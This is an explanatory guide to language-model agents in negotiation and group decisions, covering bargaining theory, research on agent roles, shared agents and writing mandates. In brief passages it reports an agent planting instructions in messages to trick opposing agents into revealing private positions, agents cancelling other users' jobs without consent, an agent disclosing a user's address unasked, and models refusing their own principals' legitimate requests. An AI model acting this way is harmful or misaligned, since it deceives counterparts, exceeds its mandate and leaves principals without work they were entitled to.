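# Using language models in negotiation and group decisions: irrational and biased outputs, and how to guard against them

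## Bargaining, group decisions and the parts language models now play in them

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions, follow instructions and hold a conversation. Companies and individuals now use language models to haggle over prices, prepare for negotiations and help groups choose between options. A model set up to act over several steps, for example by making and accepting offers, is called an agent. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and the other side of the negotiation, whether a person or another agent, is the counterpart.

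Economists and psychologists studied bargaining and group choice for decades before language models were involved in either. Much of their vocabulary also applies to models, including fairly strict meanings for "irrational" and "biased", words that people often use loosely for results they dislike.

### A bicycle for sale

A seller will accept no less than $40 for a used bicycle, and a buyer will pay no more than $70. These are their limit prices, the worst price each would still accept (economists say "reservation price"). The $30 difference is the surplus, the total gain from a sale compared with no sale. The sale price determines how the buyer and seller divide it.

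| Outcome | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sale at $35 | $35 | −$5 |
| Sale at $50 | $20 | $10 |
| Sale at $55 | $15 | $15 |
| Sale at $75 | −$5 | $35 |
| No sale | $0 | $0 |

The sales at $35 and $75 are losing deals, agreements that leave one party worse off than walking away. Economists call such deals individually irrational. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) penalize them in a formal model of bargaining by giving a party that breaks its own limit a payoff of minus infinity, which gains from other deals cannot offset.

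At $75, the two gains still add up to $30. The bicycle goes to the person who values it more, but the buyer overpays. Things are worse if the buyer's limit is only $30. Then no price suits both sides and there should be no sale, but an agent that is too keen to close will agree to a price anyway. Bergemann and colleagues list this among the systematic failures of leading models and attribute it to training that rewards fluency and agreeableness. The obvious safeguard is an acceptance check, a few lines of ordinary program code outside the model that block any purchase above $70, whatever the model has written.

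Time matters too, because each further round of offers reduces the gain if the buyer needs the bicycle for work or the seller is paying for storage. Suppose every refusal costs a tenth of what remains. The $30 is then worth $27 after one refusal and $24.30 after two, and the missing $5.70 is the delay cost. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured this cost in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The models took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and lost between 21% and 34% of the best achievable surplus to delay, depending on how costly the experiment made waiting. But two programs can exchange three offers very quickly, and Liang and Xu treat the figure as a stress test, not an estimate of what waiting costs a real firm.

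An agent's limits and deadlines come from its mandate, the goals, limits and instructions that its principal gives it. For the bicycle, a mandate might read "buy it for as little as you can, never above $70, by Saturday if possible, and do not give out my address". For an agent built on a language model, the mandate is largely the text of the prompt. Liang and Xu note that a principal can therefore instruct the agent to bargain as if it had unlimited time, even when the principal's own time is limited, whereas a human buyer is only as patient as circumstances allow.

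So far the buyer and seller have negotiated only the price. Suppose they set their limits expecting collection next week, and that Saturday delivery is worth another $15 to the buyer and costs the seller $5 in trouble. With Saturday delivery, the buyer's limit rises to $85, the seller's to $45, and the surplus to $40. A sale at $60 with Saturday delivery gives the buyer $25 and the seller $15, so each is $5 better off than with $50 and collection next week. They will never find this deal if they argue only about price. Psychologists call the underlying mistake the fixed-pie assumption, the belief that whatever one side gains the other must lose. Bergemann and colleagues cite research from the 1990s in which human negotiators routinely missed such trades, even in cooperative settings.

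### What theory predicts about the price

Any price from $40 to $70 leaves neither party with a loss. Two classic theories narrow the range. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash listed conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, among them that it leaves no gain unclaimed and treats parties in equal positions equally. He proved that only the settlement that maximises the product of the two gains meets them all. For the bicycle that product is (70 − p)(p − 40), which is largest at p = $55, an even split. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled haggling in which the parties take turns to propose and each refusal shrinks what they can still gain. Suppose the buyer's gains keep 90% of their value from one round to the next and the seller's keep 80%. The seller proposes first and has to offer the buyer only as much as the buyer could get by refusing and making the next proposal.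 The buyer would use the same reasoning to decide what to offer the seller in that next round. Solving the two conditions together gives the seller (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 36%, of the total gain, so the parties agree on a price of roughly $50.70 in the first round. If the seller were as patient as the buyer, with gains also keeping 90% of their value each round, the price would rise to about $55.80, slightly above an even split because the seller proposes first.

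Both theories assume that each side knows the other's limit, but real negotiators have good reason to keep theirs private. A buyer willing to pay $70 can get a better price by acting as though the limit were $50, and a seller willing to accept $40 can do the same by acting as though it were $60. If both do this, a worthwhile sale can fall through even though neither has made a mistake. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when limits are private and neither side can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Bergemann and colleagues cite the theorem as context for their finding that even the strongest agents they tested left some gains unrealised. Unrealised gains are therefore a reason to examine an agent more closely, but they do not by themselves prove that it was irrational.

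### Groups: scattered facts, conformity and votes

A group may make a bad decision even when its members all want the same thing, because no single member has all the facts.

In 1985 the social psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus devised a way to study this, called the hidden profile. For example, four managers might be choosing between two candidates, Reed and Lane. All four have read the same file, which contains three points in Reed's favour and one in Lane's. Each manager also knows one further point in Lane's favour that the others do not, one from speaking to a former employer, another from seeing a work sample, and so on. Each manager therefore sees Reed ahead by three points to two, and a vote at the start of the meeting would go unanimously to Reed. If the managers shared everything they knew, Lane would lead by five points to three.

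Discussion should bring out the facts that only some members have, but it often doesn't, because nobody knows which of their facts are new to the others. The managers discuss the file they have all read, find that they agree, and stop. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave tasks of this kind to groups of language models, which did far worse than a single model given all the facts.

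Conformity, which means changing one's answer to match others without good evidence for doing so, makes matters worse. Suppose one manager comes to prefer Lane after the call with the former employer, but switches after hearing three colleagues back Reed. The switch is ordinary learning if the colleagues gave reasons the manager had not considered. But if the manager switched only because three people disagreed, the group has probably lost the fact from the phone call. The number of people who hold a view can be evidence for it, but only if they reached it separately. Here the three colleagues all read the same file, so their agreement is little more evidence than one colleague's opinion.

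The benefit of voting also depends on whether voters make the same mistakes. If each voter is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 78% of the time and a majority of five about 84%, because the others usually outvote one voter's mistake. If all the voters go wrong on the same questions, the majority is right 70% of the time however many of them there are. Voting can even reduce accuracy. When independent voters are each right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right about 35% of the time. Copies of one language model with the same instructions and documents are likely to make the same mistakes, so five matching answers from them may be much weaker evidence than five matching answers from independent voters. A hidden profile is an extreme case, in which the shared facts push everyone towards the same mistake.

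### When a result counts as irrational, and when as biased

An agent's conduct is irrational here if it accepts losing deals, wastes surplus, or changes its answers in response to irrelevant facts. Losing deals are the easiest to identify, since that requires only the price and the agent's limit. Surplus is wasted when a worthwhile sale fails, when a sale takes too many rounds, or when nobody raises a term that would have made the deal more valuable, such as Saturday delivery. Wasted surplus is harder to attribute to irrationality, because Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that even rational parties can miss worthwhile deals when neither knows the other's valuation.

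It takes an experiment to detect whether irrelevant facts affect a model's judgment. If a model values the bicycle at $60 when the advertisement's reference number is 900 and at $45 when the number is 100, something is wrong, because the reference number is unrelated to the bicycle's value. A seller's opening price is a harder case because it may be evidence of the seller's limit or the state of the market, so a sensible buyer might move a little on hearing it. Anchoring occurs when a number shifts a valuation more than its relevance justifies. People are prone to it. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler in which the first offer shifted the other side's point of reference and predicted the final price.

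"Biased" covers two faults that a single deal will seldom reveal. One is a systematic lean towards one side. A model that mediates between buyers and sellers in similar positions and keeps settling near $62 leans towards sellers, even though each deal leaves both parties better off. Whether a lean is a fault depends on the mandate, since a seller's own agent is supposed to favour the seller. Some leans are built into the model. When Liang and Xu had models bargain against copies of themselves with the same prompt, the buyer's side took on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen.

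The other fault is terms that differ by identity. For example, two buyers with the same limit send the same messages, but their names suggest different ethnic backgrounds, and one pays $50 while the other pays $56. An acceptance check set at $70 would pass both sales.

An unusual tactic that makes money is neither irrational nor biased. A seller's agent that opens at $150 for the bicycle may look faulty, but this can be a good strategy. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, and the most successful model opened far above cost, then conceded in order to close. It took the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals. The models differed in many other ways, so the tournament doesn't establish that high openings caused the success, but it does show that a strange-looking offer is poor evidence of a fault. Preparation that no human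 would bother with is also poor evidence of a fault. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes a contest organised by researchers at MIT, with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, whose overall winner reasoned through a written preparation before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. Another strong entrant did well by planting instructions in its messages that tricked opposing agents into revealing their private positions. This was profitable and, in the narrow sense, rational, but it was dishonest, so a principal who objects to it has to forbid it separately.

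### Where models are at work at the end of 2026

Automated negotiation has its longest record in supplier contracts. Large companies buy from thousands of small suppliers, and each contract is too small to justify a negotiator's time. Fortune (2021) reported that Walmart was using software from the start-up Pactum for such contracts. The article's figures for the gains, 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability per supplier deal, came from Pactum's co-founder.

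*How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025), written by two academics who have studied the subject for more than six years, gives the best account of what companies have handed over to AI. It reports that Walmart lets AI negotiate replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, the software negotiates and a human expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used semi-autonomous systems for maintenance and operations contracts, which in Revilla and Saenz's scheme means that the software may adjust prices within set limits while people make the critical decisions. PYMNTS correctly describes Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as companies "running AI negotiators at scale", but that description omits whether a person or the software makes the final decision, which is the difference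 that matters most to anyone copying them.

It is also unclear how much of this work language models do. Revilla and Saenz mostly write of "AI", and Walmart's use of Pactum predates the current generation of models. Liang and Xu describe Pactum's products at Walmart as language-model agents, but they cite Pactum's own website for this. The strongest claim the evidence supports is that several very large companies let software negotiate binding terms with suppliers, and that language models now generate at least part of the dialogue.

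Sellers of these systems claim much more. Vertice (2026), which sells purchasing software, announced in September that its agent Ana had already negotiated $500 million of spending in more than 4,000 negotiations. That figure measures volume, so it doesn't show whether the buyers got better terms than they would have otherwise. Pactum's *Capture savings* page advertises thousands of simultaneous negotiations within limits that the customer sets before launch, with anything outside them going to the customer's staff. The boldest claim, in the trade magazine Supply & Demand Chain Executive, is that AI "removes unconscious biases that can influence human negotiators". Replacing a human negotiator does remove that person's biases, but it also introduces any biases the model has, such as those that Liang and Xu measured, and nobody can rule these out without testing for them.

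More than 75% of companies are not considering handing the full purchasing cycle to AI, according to CNews' Russian report *Бизнес использует ИИ в закупках, но не готов доверить ему выбор поставщиков* ("Businesses use AI in purchasing but are not ready to trust it to choose suppliers", 2026).

The change has been much faster among consumers. Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the United States in September 2026. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) describes a product that can read its user's email, negotiate on the user's behalf and pay with the user's card. According to Meta, a control system makes the agent ask the user before it does anything consequential. Meta also says that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created Muse agents in the first month and a half. This figure measures sign-ups, not how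 many of those agents have ever bargained.

NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes a retired technology worker in Houston, Bob Lindsey, whose AI agent cancelled one subscription by telephone and negotiated a lower price for another, saving him about $500 a year. Another user told NPR that his agent had given his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission. Two stories can't establish how often agents succeed or fail, but the second shows why an agent's mandate has to cover information as well as money.

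OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, became available to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan on 2 December (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). They pay through ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service that OpenAI introduced in November. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the user reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase, then approves it with a face or fingerprint scan. The payment network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. OpenAI first offered the service to US subscribers on a more expensive plan. In December it extended the service to eligible US users of the $20 plan and still required users to approve every purchase, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI把主动型个人助理Dots推向ChatGPT Plus用户，可盯账单降价并在授权后付款* (2026).

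For now, the typical consumer agent searches and haggles, but a person still approves the purchase. The companies involved expect agents to need less approval over time. OpenAI foresees users letting agents make purchases on their own, within limits on amount, category or period, and Visa told Fortune (2026) that it expects people to approve most agents' purchases only "at first".

Companies differ on whether they let agents buy from them. United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. Walmart, however, has introduced tools that let customers' agents shop and complete transactions, as KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports.

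Agents that bargain for private sellers are at an earlier stage. *FishBargain* (2025) presents one for people selling second-hand goods on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu, a real-life setting close to the bicycle case. One component extracts prices from the conversation, a second plans the next move and a third writes the message. Its developers describe the project as only just started. In an experiment called Project Deal, Anthropic let agents trade belongings on behalf of the employees who owned them.

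Advice is harder to count because it doesn't produce a contract. An advisor proposes while a person decides, a coach comments on a person's own proposal, and a delegate acts for the person. One product can switch between these roles within a day. Lindsey's agent first gave advice. It found that shirts he had bought were now on sale and, after the shop refused to match the price, suggested wording for a second request. Lindsey sent it himself and got $54.11 back. The agent's later telephone calls about his subscriptions were delegation. Revilla and Saenz describe software that companies use to draft terms, flag risks or simulate the effect of a 15% tariff before a price negotiation, while people do the negotiating.

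Researchers have tried many other arrangements. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviews 113 papers on decisions that people make with a model's help and sorts the designs into 17 recurring patterns of roles. The review covers what researchers have built and studied, not how many people use each pattern. Everyday use in meetings is more modest. The main video-calling products offer assistants that transcribe the discussion and summarise it afterwards. Even a summary can sway a group's decision if it repeats what everyone said and leaves out a remark that only one member could have made. A model could do more as a facilitator, a neutral participant that guides the discussion but has no vote. It could ask each of the four managers what they know about Lane that is not in the file.

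## Choosing a role for the model: advisor, coach, delegate or shared agent

Before anyone writes a mandate, they have to settle who proposes, who decides, and whether each person has an agent or several people share one. Take the buyer of the bicycle. An advisor might suggest opening at $45, and the buyer would send that offer, change it or ignore it. A coach would wait until the buyer had drafted an offer of $60 and then comment that it leaves only $10 of room below the limit. A delegate would send the offers itself and close the sale. (A facilitator belongs in meetings and hardly arises in a two-party sale.)

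One model can fill all these roles, but its answers may differ between them. Chappidi and colleagues found that changing a model's role on clinical cases could change its conclusions. They also warn that a model asked for a second opinion may lean towards a person's view if it has already seen it, and that the person may then mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. The same risk applies to coaching.

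### People prefer an advisor but may do better with a delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compares the three roles most directly. In the study, 243 people bargained over coloured chips in groups of three. The game comes from an earlier study, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Everyone values a green chip at 50 cents, and each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for each other colour. Players take turns to offer some chips of one colour for some of another, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. The game ends after nine offers, and a player's surplus is the rise in the value of their chips.

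Suppose two players both value green chips at 50 cents, but the first values blue chips at 60 cents and the second values them at 90. The first player would lose 10 cents by swapping one blue for one green, so the two can't reach a deal if they insist on trading equal numbers. If the first player gives two blues for three greens, each player gains 30 cents. Trading twice as many chips at the same rate would double both gains, because a player's tenth blue chip is worth as much as the first. Players therefore gain more from large trades at uneven rates, which people tend to avoid.

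Each group played three games in random order, one with access to an advisor, one with a coach and one with a delegate. All three assistants ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could act without help on any turn. They could read the delegate's reasons but could not veto or change its move. Nobody could see whether another player was using AI.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
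| Players who would choose it for a future game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in group surplus, in percentage points of the best achievable | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Share of offers that players made with AI | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, offers made with AI | $3.20 | $2.90 | $3.29 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, offers made without AI | $2.68 | $2.75 | $3.11 |

Another 21% of players wanted no AI. Those who chose the advisor often mentioned control, and one liked still having "full control". But the instructions, by design, gave no information about how well the model played, so these players were not knowingly giving up money to keep control.

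Groups without AI captured 53.7% of the best achievable surplus. Only access to the delegate raised this share significantly, by 8.4 percentage points, and that result is fragile. If the delegate made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance in about 3% of experiments. But Zhu and colleagues made three such comparisons, and correcting for this raised the figure to 10%, above the usual 5% threshold. The experiment gives a reason to try delegation in a similar setting, but it doesn't settle whether delegation increases group surplus.

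### How much people's edits explain

Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call a human filter. The same model wrote the proposals in all three roles. The delegate's offers went to the other players unchanged, but in the advisor and coach games people decided whether to use the model's suggestions. They ignored the advisor on nearly half of their own offers. When they did ask it for an offer, they changed the suggestion 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Coaching had even less effect. Only 30.5% of users changed their offer after reading the coach's comments, and when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first decision 96% of the time.

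This filter exists, but edits explain little of the gap between the advisor and the delegate. Accepted offers made with the advisor's help, including edited ones, were worth $3.20 on average, compared with $3.29 for the delegate's. Multiplying the averages by the number of accepted trades gives a total gain of about $926 in the advisor games and $1,105 in the delegate games. About $158 of that $179 difference comes from offers people made without AI. It is harder to explain why these unaided offers were so much better when a delegate was available.

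The delegate's bolder offers may have improved trading for everyone. Players who never used the delegate for an offer gained 21.6% more than players in the groups without AI, and slightly more than the delegate's own users. If this effect is real, delegates helped their counterparts instead of exploiting them. But the evidence is weak. The result narrowly misses the 5% significance threshold even before correction, and players chose for themselves whether to delegate, so the strongest bargainers may have preferred to play alone. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and draw a comparison with the advisor games, which contained about as many good AI-assisted trades, yet players there who made all their offers without AI gained nothing extra. The counterparts also believed they were dealing with people, and might have been warier had they known they were facing a machine.

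The set-up favoured the delegate in other ways. The model took more than ten seconds of each sixty-second turn to answer, which left users of the advisor and coach less time to think. The groups without AI came from the earlier study, so differences between the two sets of participants could also have affected the result. Most importantly, the game gave every player's goal an exact value in cents, and Zhu and colleagues had already checked that the model could pursue it better than people. In simulations, groups made up entirely of their agents captured 59.5% of the best achievable surplus, against 53.7% for people. A delegate also passes on the model's mistakes, so where the model bargains worse than the person it represents, having that person filter its suggestions would be an advantage.

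People's caution may also have a benefit that the game left out. An even swap can show a colleague or a regular supplier that the proposer is trustworthy, but strangers in a nine-turn game had no need to show this. For real systems, Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise called a veto window, in which the agent's offer waits in a queue and goes out unless the principal objects in time. The agent can then proceed without a response, which it can't do if the principal must approve the finished deal. They have not tested this, and they warn that a principal who feels obliged to check every offer will save little effort.

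### Choosing what kind of program bargains

A principal who decides to delegate can use a program written for the task instead of a language model. Qian and colleagues compared both with human players in the chip game. They had 216 people play 144 games with two, three or four colours of chip. They then replayed the same starting positions with groups of language models, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with groups of Bayesian agents, which were small programs written for the game.

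A Bayesian agent starts with a list of the values the other players might place on each colour. Every time someone accepts or declines an offer, the agent rules out the values that would make that decision irrational. On its turn, it multiplies its gain from each possible trade by the probability that someone will accept, and proposes the trade with the highest result.

The Bayesian agents gained the most. In the three-colour game they captured 80% of the best achievable surplus, compared with 62% for GPT-4o, 59% for people and 42% for Gemini. Other players often refused the agents' offers, because the agents usually asked for more chips than they gave, but each accepted offer earned the proposer $3.17 on average.

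GPT-4o and the human players reached similar totals in different ways. In accepted offers, human proposers gave about one chip for each chip they received and gained $1.21. GPT-4o gave almost 1.8 chips for each one it received and gained only $0.44. The other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted such offers, so the surplus stayed within the group. But by accepting early, models often traded away chips they needed for a better offer a turn or two later.

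A buyer's agent can't count on the other side being as generous. Qian and colleagues never mixed different kinds of player, so GPT-4o achieved its 62% against equally generous copies of itself. That result is weak evidence of how much a GPT-4o delegate would win from a person, and weaker evidence of how it would do against a program that asks for more than it gives. The models also date from 2024. The method is still useful, because comparing totals alone would have made GPT-4o look like a fair substitute for a human negotiator.

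A system's performance depends on its prompt and surrounding software as well as the model. Qian and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could not reliably propose valid trades, and about 90% of its offers were one chip for one chip. Zhu and colleagues later used the same model, with different instructions and a fixed output format, to build the agent that outperformed people. Anyone choosing a role for a model therefore has to test the complete system in that role, because the model's results in another system may not carry over.

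Bayesian agents have a narrower use than language models. They cannot calculate anything until someone specifies the rules, the possible values and the goal, and they cannot read a supplier's email about a late shipment. Qian and colleagues suggest having a language model handle the conversation while a planning program chooses the trades. This suits purchases where the deal depends mostly on price and quantity.

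A delegate also has to talk directly to the counterpart, who can press it for information or concessions. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests whether agents stay loyal under such pressure. Some models resisted it and still carried out their principals' legitimate requests, while others refused so broadly that they turned down requests from their own principals too.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

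When several people need something from the same budget or calendar, each can have a personal agent, or a single agent can receive everyone's requests. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these two arrangements, calling the single agent a coordinator, in 77 scenarios with up to five recent models. The separate agents could exchange messages in some runs but not in others.

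In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all the jobs they wanted to run. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, a team whose agents could send messages achieved 30%, and a team without messages achieved 7%. In the second setting, four programmers' agents competed to get corrections into a software release before a deadline. The coordinator achieved 92% of the best possible value and the team achieved 81%.

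The third was a fully booked clinic, where an agent had to fit in an urgent patient and rebook the patient who lost the slot. When the facts about an urgent case arrived over several calls, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with 93% of patients as a coordinator but only 57% as a team. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the figures were 97% and 93%. The gap between the two setups for this model depended heavily on whether information was scattered, as it is in a hidden profile. Missing information was not the whole problem, because in 80% of the scattered cases where Opus 5's teams failed to get the patient an appointment, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end.

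In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one person had a request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Coordinators met the request about twice as often as teams with messages. In at least 94% of teams' completed orders and bookings, the agent that placed the order or booking had been sent the request, but it had the message in view when it did so only 47% to 67% of the time. The agents also overrode one another. In 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request, such as removing the requested item.

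Larger teams did worse partly because many agents never acted. In the computing setting, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between four and seven times per run. Opus 5 never did so. These interventions usually coincided with higher group scores, so a measure of total value alone would reward them, but a researcher whose job was cancelled would probably object.

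Separate agents can do well if they are organised. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight Claude agents then did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen still did not. In the clinic, three plain instructions, including one to book the patient before ending the call, raised the success rate of Opus 5's teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. For group orders, the best remedy was ordinary software that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. With this block, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were simply run again. Each remedy suited its own setting, so choosing one requires first finding out how the team fails.

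All four settings left room for compromise, and the researchers, programmers, patients and diners had little reason to hide anything from a shared agent. The parties to a sale have more reason to, because an agent serving both sides of the bicycle sale, for example, would know both limits, and every dollar it moved the price would help one side at the other's expense. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, treat a shared agent as needing explicit rules about whose request takes precedence and who may learn what. *Harness-MU* (2026) proposes a strict version, in which the agent must reject any action that leaks one user's private information, however much the others would gain. Opposing parties can use a neutral intermediary on narrower terms. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a confidential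 one whose proposals took effect only if both sides accepted them. For ordinary bargaining, it is safer to use one agent for people on the same side and separate agents for opposing sides.

### Matching the role to the situation

Zhu and colleagues compared advisors, coaches and delegates only in games worth a few dollars, so applying their results to larger deals takes some judgement. The number of deals matters because a firm with hundreds of similar contracts can measure and correct a delegate's errors, while someone selling a house gets one attempt. How well the principal can measure the goal matters even more, since a delegate can pursue only what its mandate specifies. If the stakes are high or the outcome is irreversible, a person should make the decision regardless of the other considerations.

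| Role | Stakes of one deal | Can the deal be reversed? | How measurable is the goal? | Number of deals | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | High | With difficulty | Partly; quality or trust also matters | Few | Yearly contract with a main supplier |
| Coach | High | With difficulty | Poorly; much of it is in the person's head | One or a few, with time to prepare | Pay negotiation |
| Delegate | Low, with a fixed limit | Easily, or the loss is small | Almost fully, by price, quantity and date | Hundreds or more | Restocking low-margin goods |
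| Delegate with a veto window | Moderate | Until the window closes | Mostly | Dozens | Renewing software subscriptions |
| One shared agent | Low to moderate | Usually | Well, by a goal the users share | Frequent requests for one resource | Team calendar or computing budget |
| Separate agents with a lead | Low to moderate | Usually | Well, once someone sets the priorities | Frequent requests from a small group | Departments sharing a budget but keeping their own files private |

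## Telling the agent what its principal wants and will accept

A vague mandate wastes a few dollars when someone is buying one bicycle, but a company that uses one mandate for hundreds of supplier negotiations repeats any mistake in it each time. This is why Liang and Xu warn that automation multiplies systematic errors along with gains.

Here is a mandate that many people might write for the bicycle:

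> Get me a good deal on this bicycle. I can go up to $70, but I'd really like it by Saturday. Be friendly but firm.

The most expensive omission from the agent's instructions is that this buyer would pay up to $85, rather than $70, for delivery on Saturday. Suppose the seller offers the bicycle for $62 if the buyer collects it next week, or for $72 delivered on Saturday. Collection would leave the buyer $8 better off and delivery $13, but the agent will probably turn down delivery because $72 is more than $70. The instruction to be "friendly but firm" also leaves the agent to guess whether "a good deal" means the lowest possible price or any quick sale under the limit, whether it may tell the seller about Saturday, and what to do if the seller mentions a bent wheel.

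A better mandate is longer, but still takes only a few minutes to write:

> Buy this bicycle for as little as you can. I don't expect to deal with this seller again. The most I would pay is $70 if I can collect it by Wednesday, and $3 less for each day after that. Delivery this Saturday is worth $15 more to me, so my limit for that is $85. Treat these limits as ceilings and aim for $50, or $60 with delivery. You may say that I would like delivery and can pay at once. Don't reveal my limits or that I need the bicycle for work, and don't say anything untrue. Don't give out my address until I have approved a delivery. You may accept any price at least $10 below the limit that applies. Ask me about any price closer to the limit, any damage that the advertisement doesn't mention, and any term I haven't covered. If I don't answer, don't accept. Stop if there is no deal by Friday of next week.

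### Limits, trade-offs and the cost of waiting

The second paragraph of that mandate can be written as a formula for the buyer's gain, 70 + 15d − 3t − p, where p is the price, d is 1 for Saturday delivery and 0 otherwise, and t is the number of days after Wednesday that the buyer has to wait. The buyer loses on any deal where the result is negative. Each day of waiting costs the buyer $3, so an agent that delays collection from Wednesday to Friday to save $5 leaves its principal $1 worse off. The acceptance check has to use the same formula. A check fixed at $70 would block the good delivery offer at $72 and pass a price of $69 for collection five days after Wednesday, when the bicycle is worth only $55 to the buyer.

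Few people can state such exchange rates right away. Choosing between two complete deals, such as $62 with collection and $72 with delivery, is easier, and a few such choices narrow down what delivery is worth to them. For a supplier contract, the agent needs a rate for every issue it might trade against price, such as how large a discount would justify paying 30 days sooner.

The mandate includes a target as well as a limit because an agent may otherwise treat the limit as its target. In Orium's *Building Agents?*, a developer describes raising a buyer agent's ceiling from $88 to $94, after which the agent bid exactly $94 in all four runs. The developer blamed the rules of the negotiation more than the wording. At first, the seller's agent could only concede or walk away. Once it could also hold its price, the settlements varied, first across three prices and later across eight. Stating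 a target is an easy precaution, but it may not be enough if the software gives the agents too few moves.

### What the agent may reveal, and when it has to ask

A personal agent that can read its principal's email has access to information it should not repeat. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests such agents in 18 kinds of negotiation, from insurance claims to sublets. Each agent receives a limit price, a threshold at which it may accept without asking, and a memory that mixes facts about the task with an average of 5.3 sensitive facts and 0.9 strategic ones. In 47% of the situations, the mandate explicitly forbids the agent to mention one sensitive fact that it might otherwise use. In 28%, some documents require the principal's consent. The agent can't see in advance which documents the principal would approve, so on every turn it can ask the principal, as well as make an offer, accept,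 reject or end the talks.

The bicycle buyer's limits and need to get to work should stay secret because they would help the seller hold out for more money, while the address is a matter of privacy and safety. But the seller may never offer Saturday delivery unless the agent brings it up, so the mandate lets the agent mention that the buyer wants delivery but not what it is worth to the buyer. The seller will also need the address to deliver the bicycle, so the mandate specifies when the agent may share it instead of banning disclosure outright.

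Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, liken a prompt to what economists call an incomplete contract, an agreement that can't provide for every contingency. The buyer's mandate will have gaps too, so the agent is instructed to ask about any term the buyer hasn't covered. How often it asks depends mostly on the size of the margin. If the margin were $30 instead of $10, the agent would ask about almost every realistic offer and effectively become an advisor.

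### What an agent learns in five minutes

Many people would rather talk to an agent than write it a page of instructions. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much an agent can learn from conversation. Anthropic employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted briefly with the company's model, Claude, about what they liked to read. Each then sent an agent onto an open trading floor to exchange the book for one they would enjoy.

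Participants also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each person's ranking with the agent's. After a five-minute chat, the agents put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as the person did, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. They reversed the person's preference in the other 39%. That is a weak basis for trading on someone's behalf, though it may be, as Anthropic says, surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

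The agents traded well with what they knew, and according to Anthropic, the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the participants. Haggling better does little for a buyer whose agent is trying to buy the wrong book. Missing information probably matters less for a bicycle, where the buyer can express most of what they want in dollars, and more for a job offer or a holiday.

A principal can easily use the ranking test before bargaining starts by listing ten possible deals, ranking them, and having the agent rank them from the mandate alone. Each pair the agent puts in the wrong order points to something the mandate leaves out or states badly. With the short bicycle mandate, an agent would probably rank $62 with collection above $72 with delivery. The buyer would then see that the mandate omits the $15 that delivery is worth to them, in time to correct it.

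### The same goal in different people's words

Participants in Project Swap wanted different books. Imas, Lee and Misra avoided that complication by giving everyone the same goal. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for an agent buying a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling it, and could test them in simulations as often as they liked. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a sale created a surplus of $4,000. Participants' bonuses rose with the surplus their agents won. For comparison, people also bargained over the car directly with each other.

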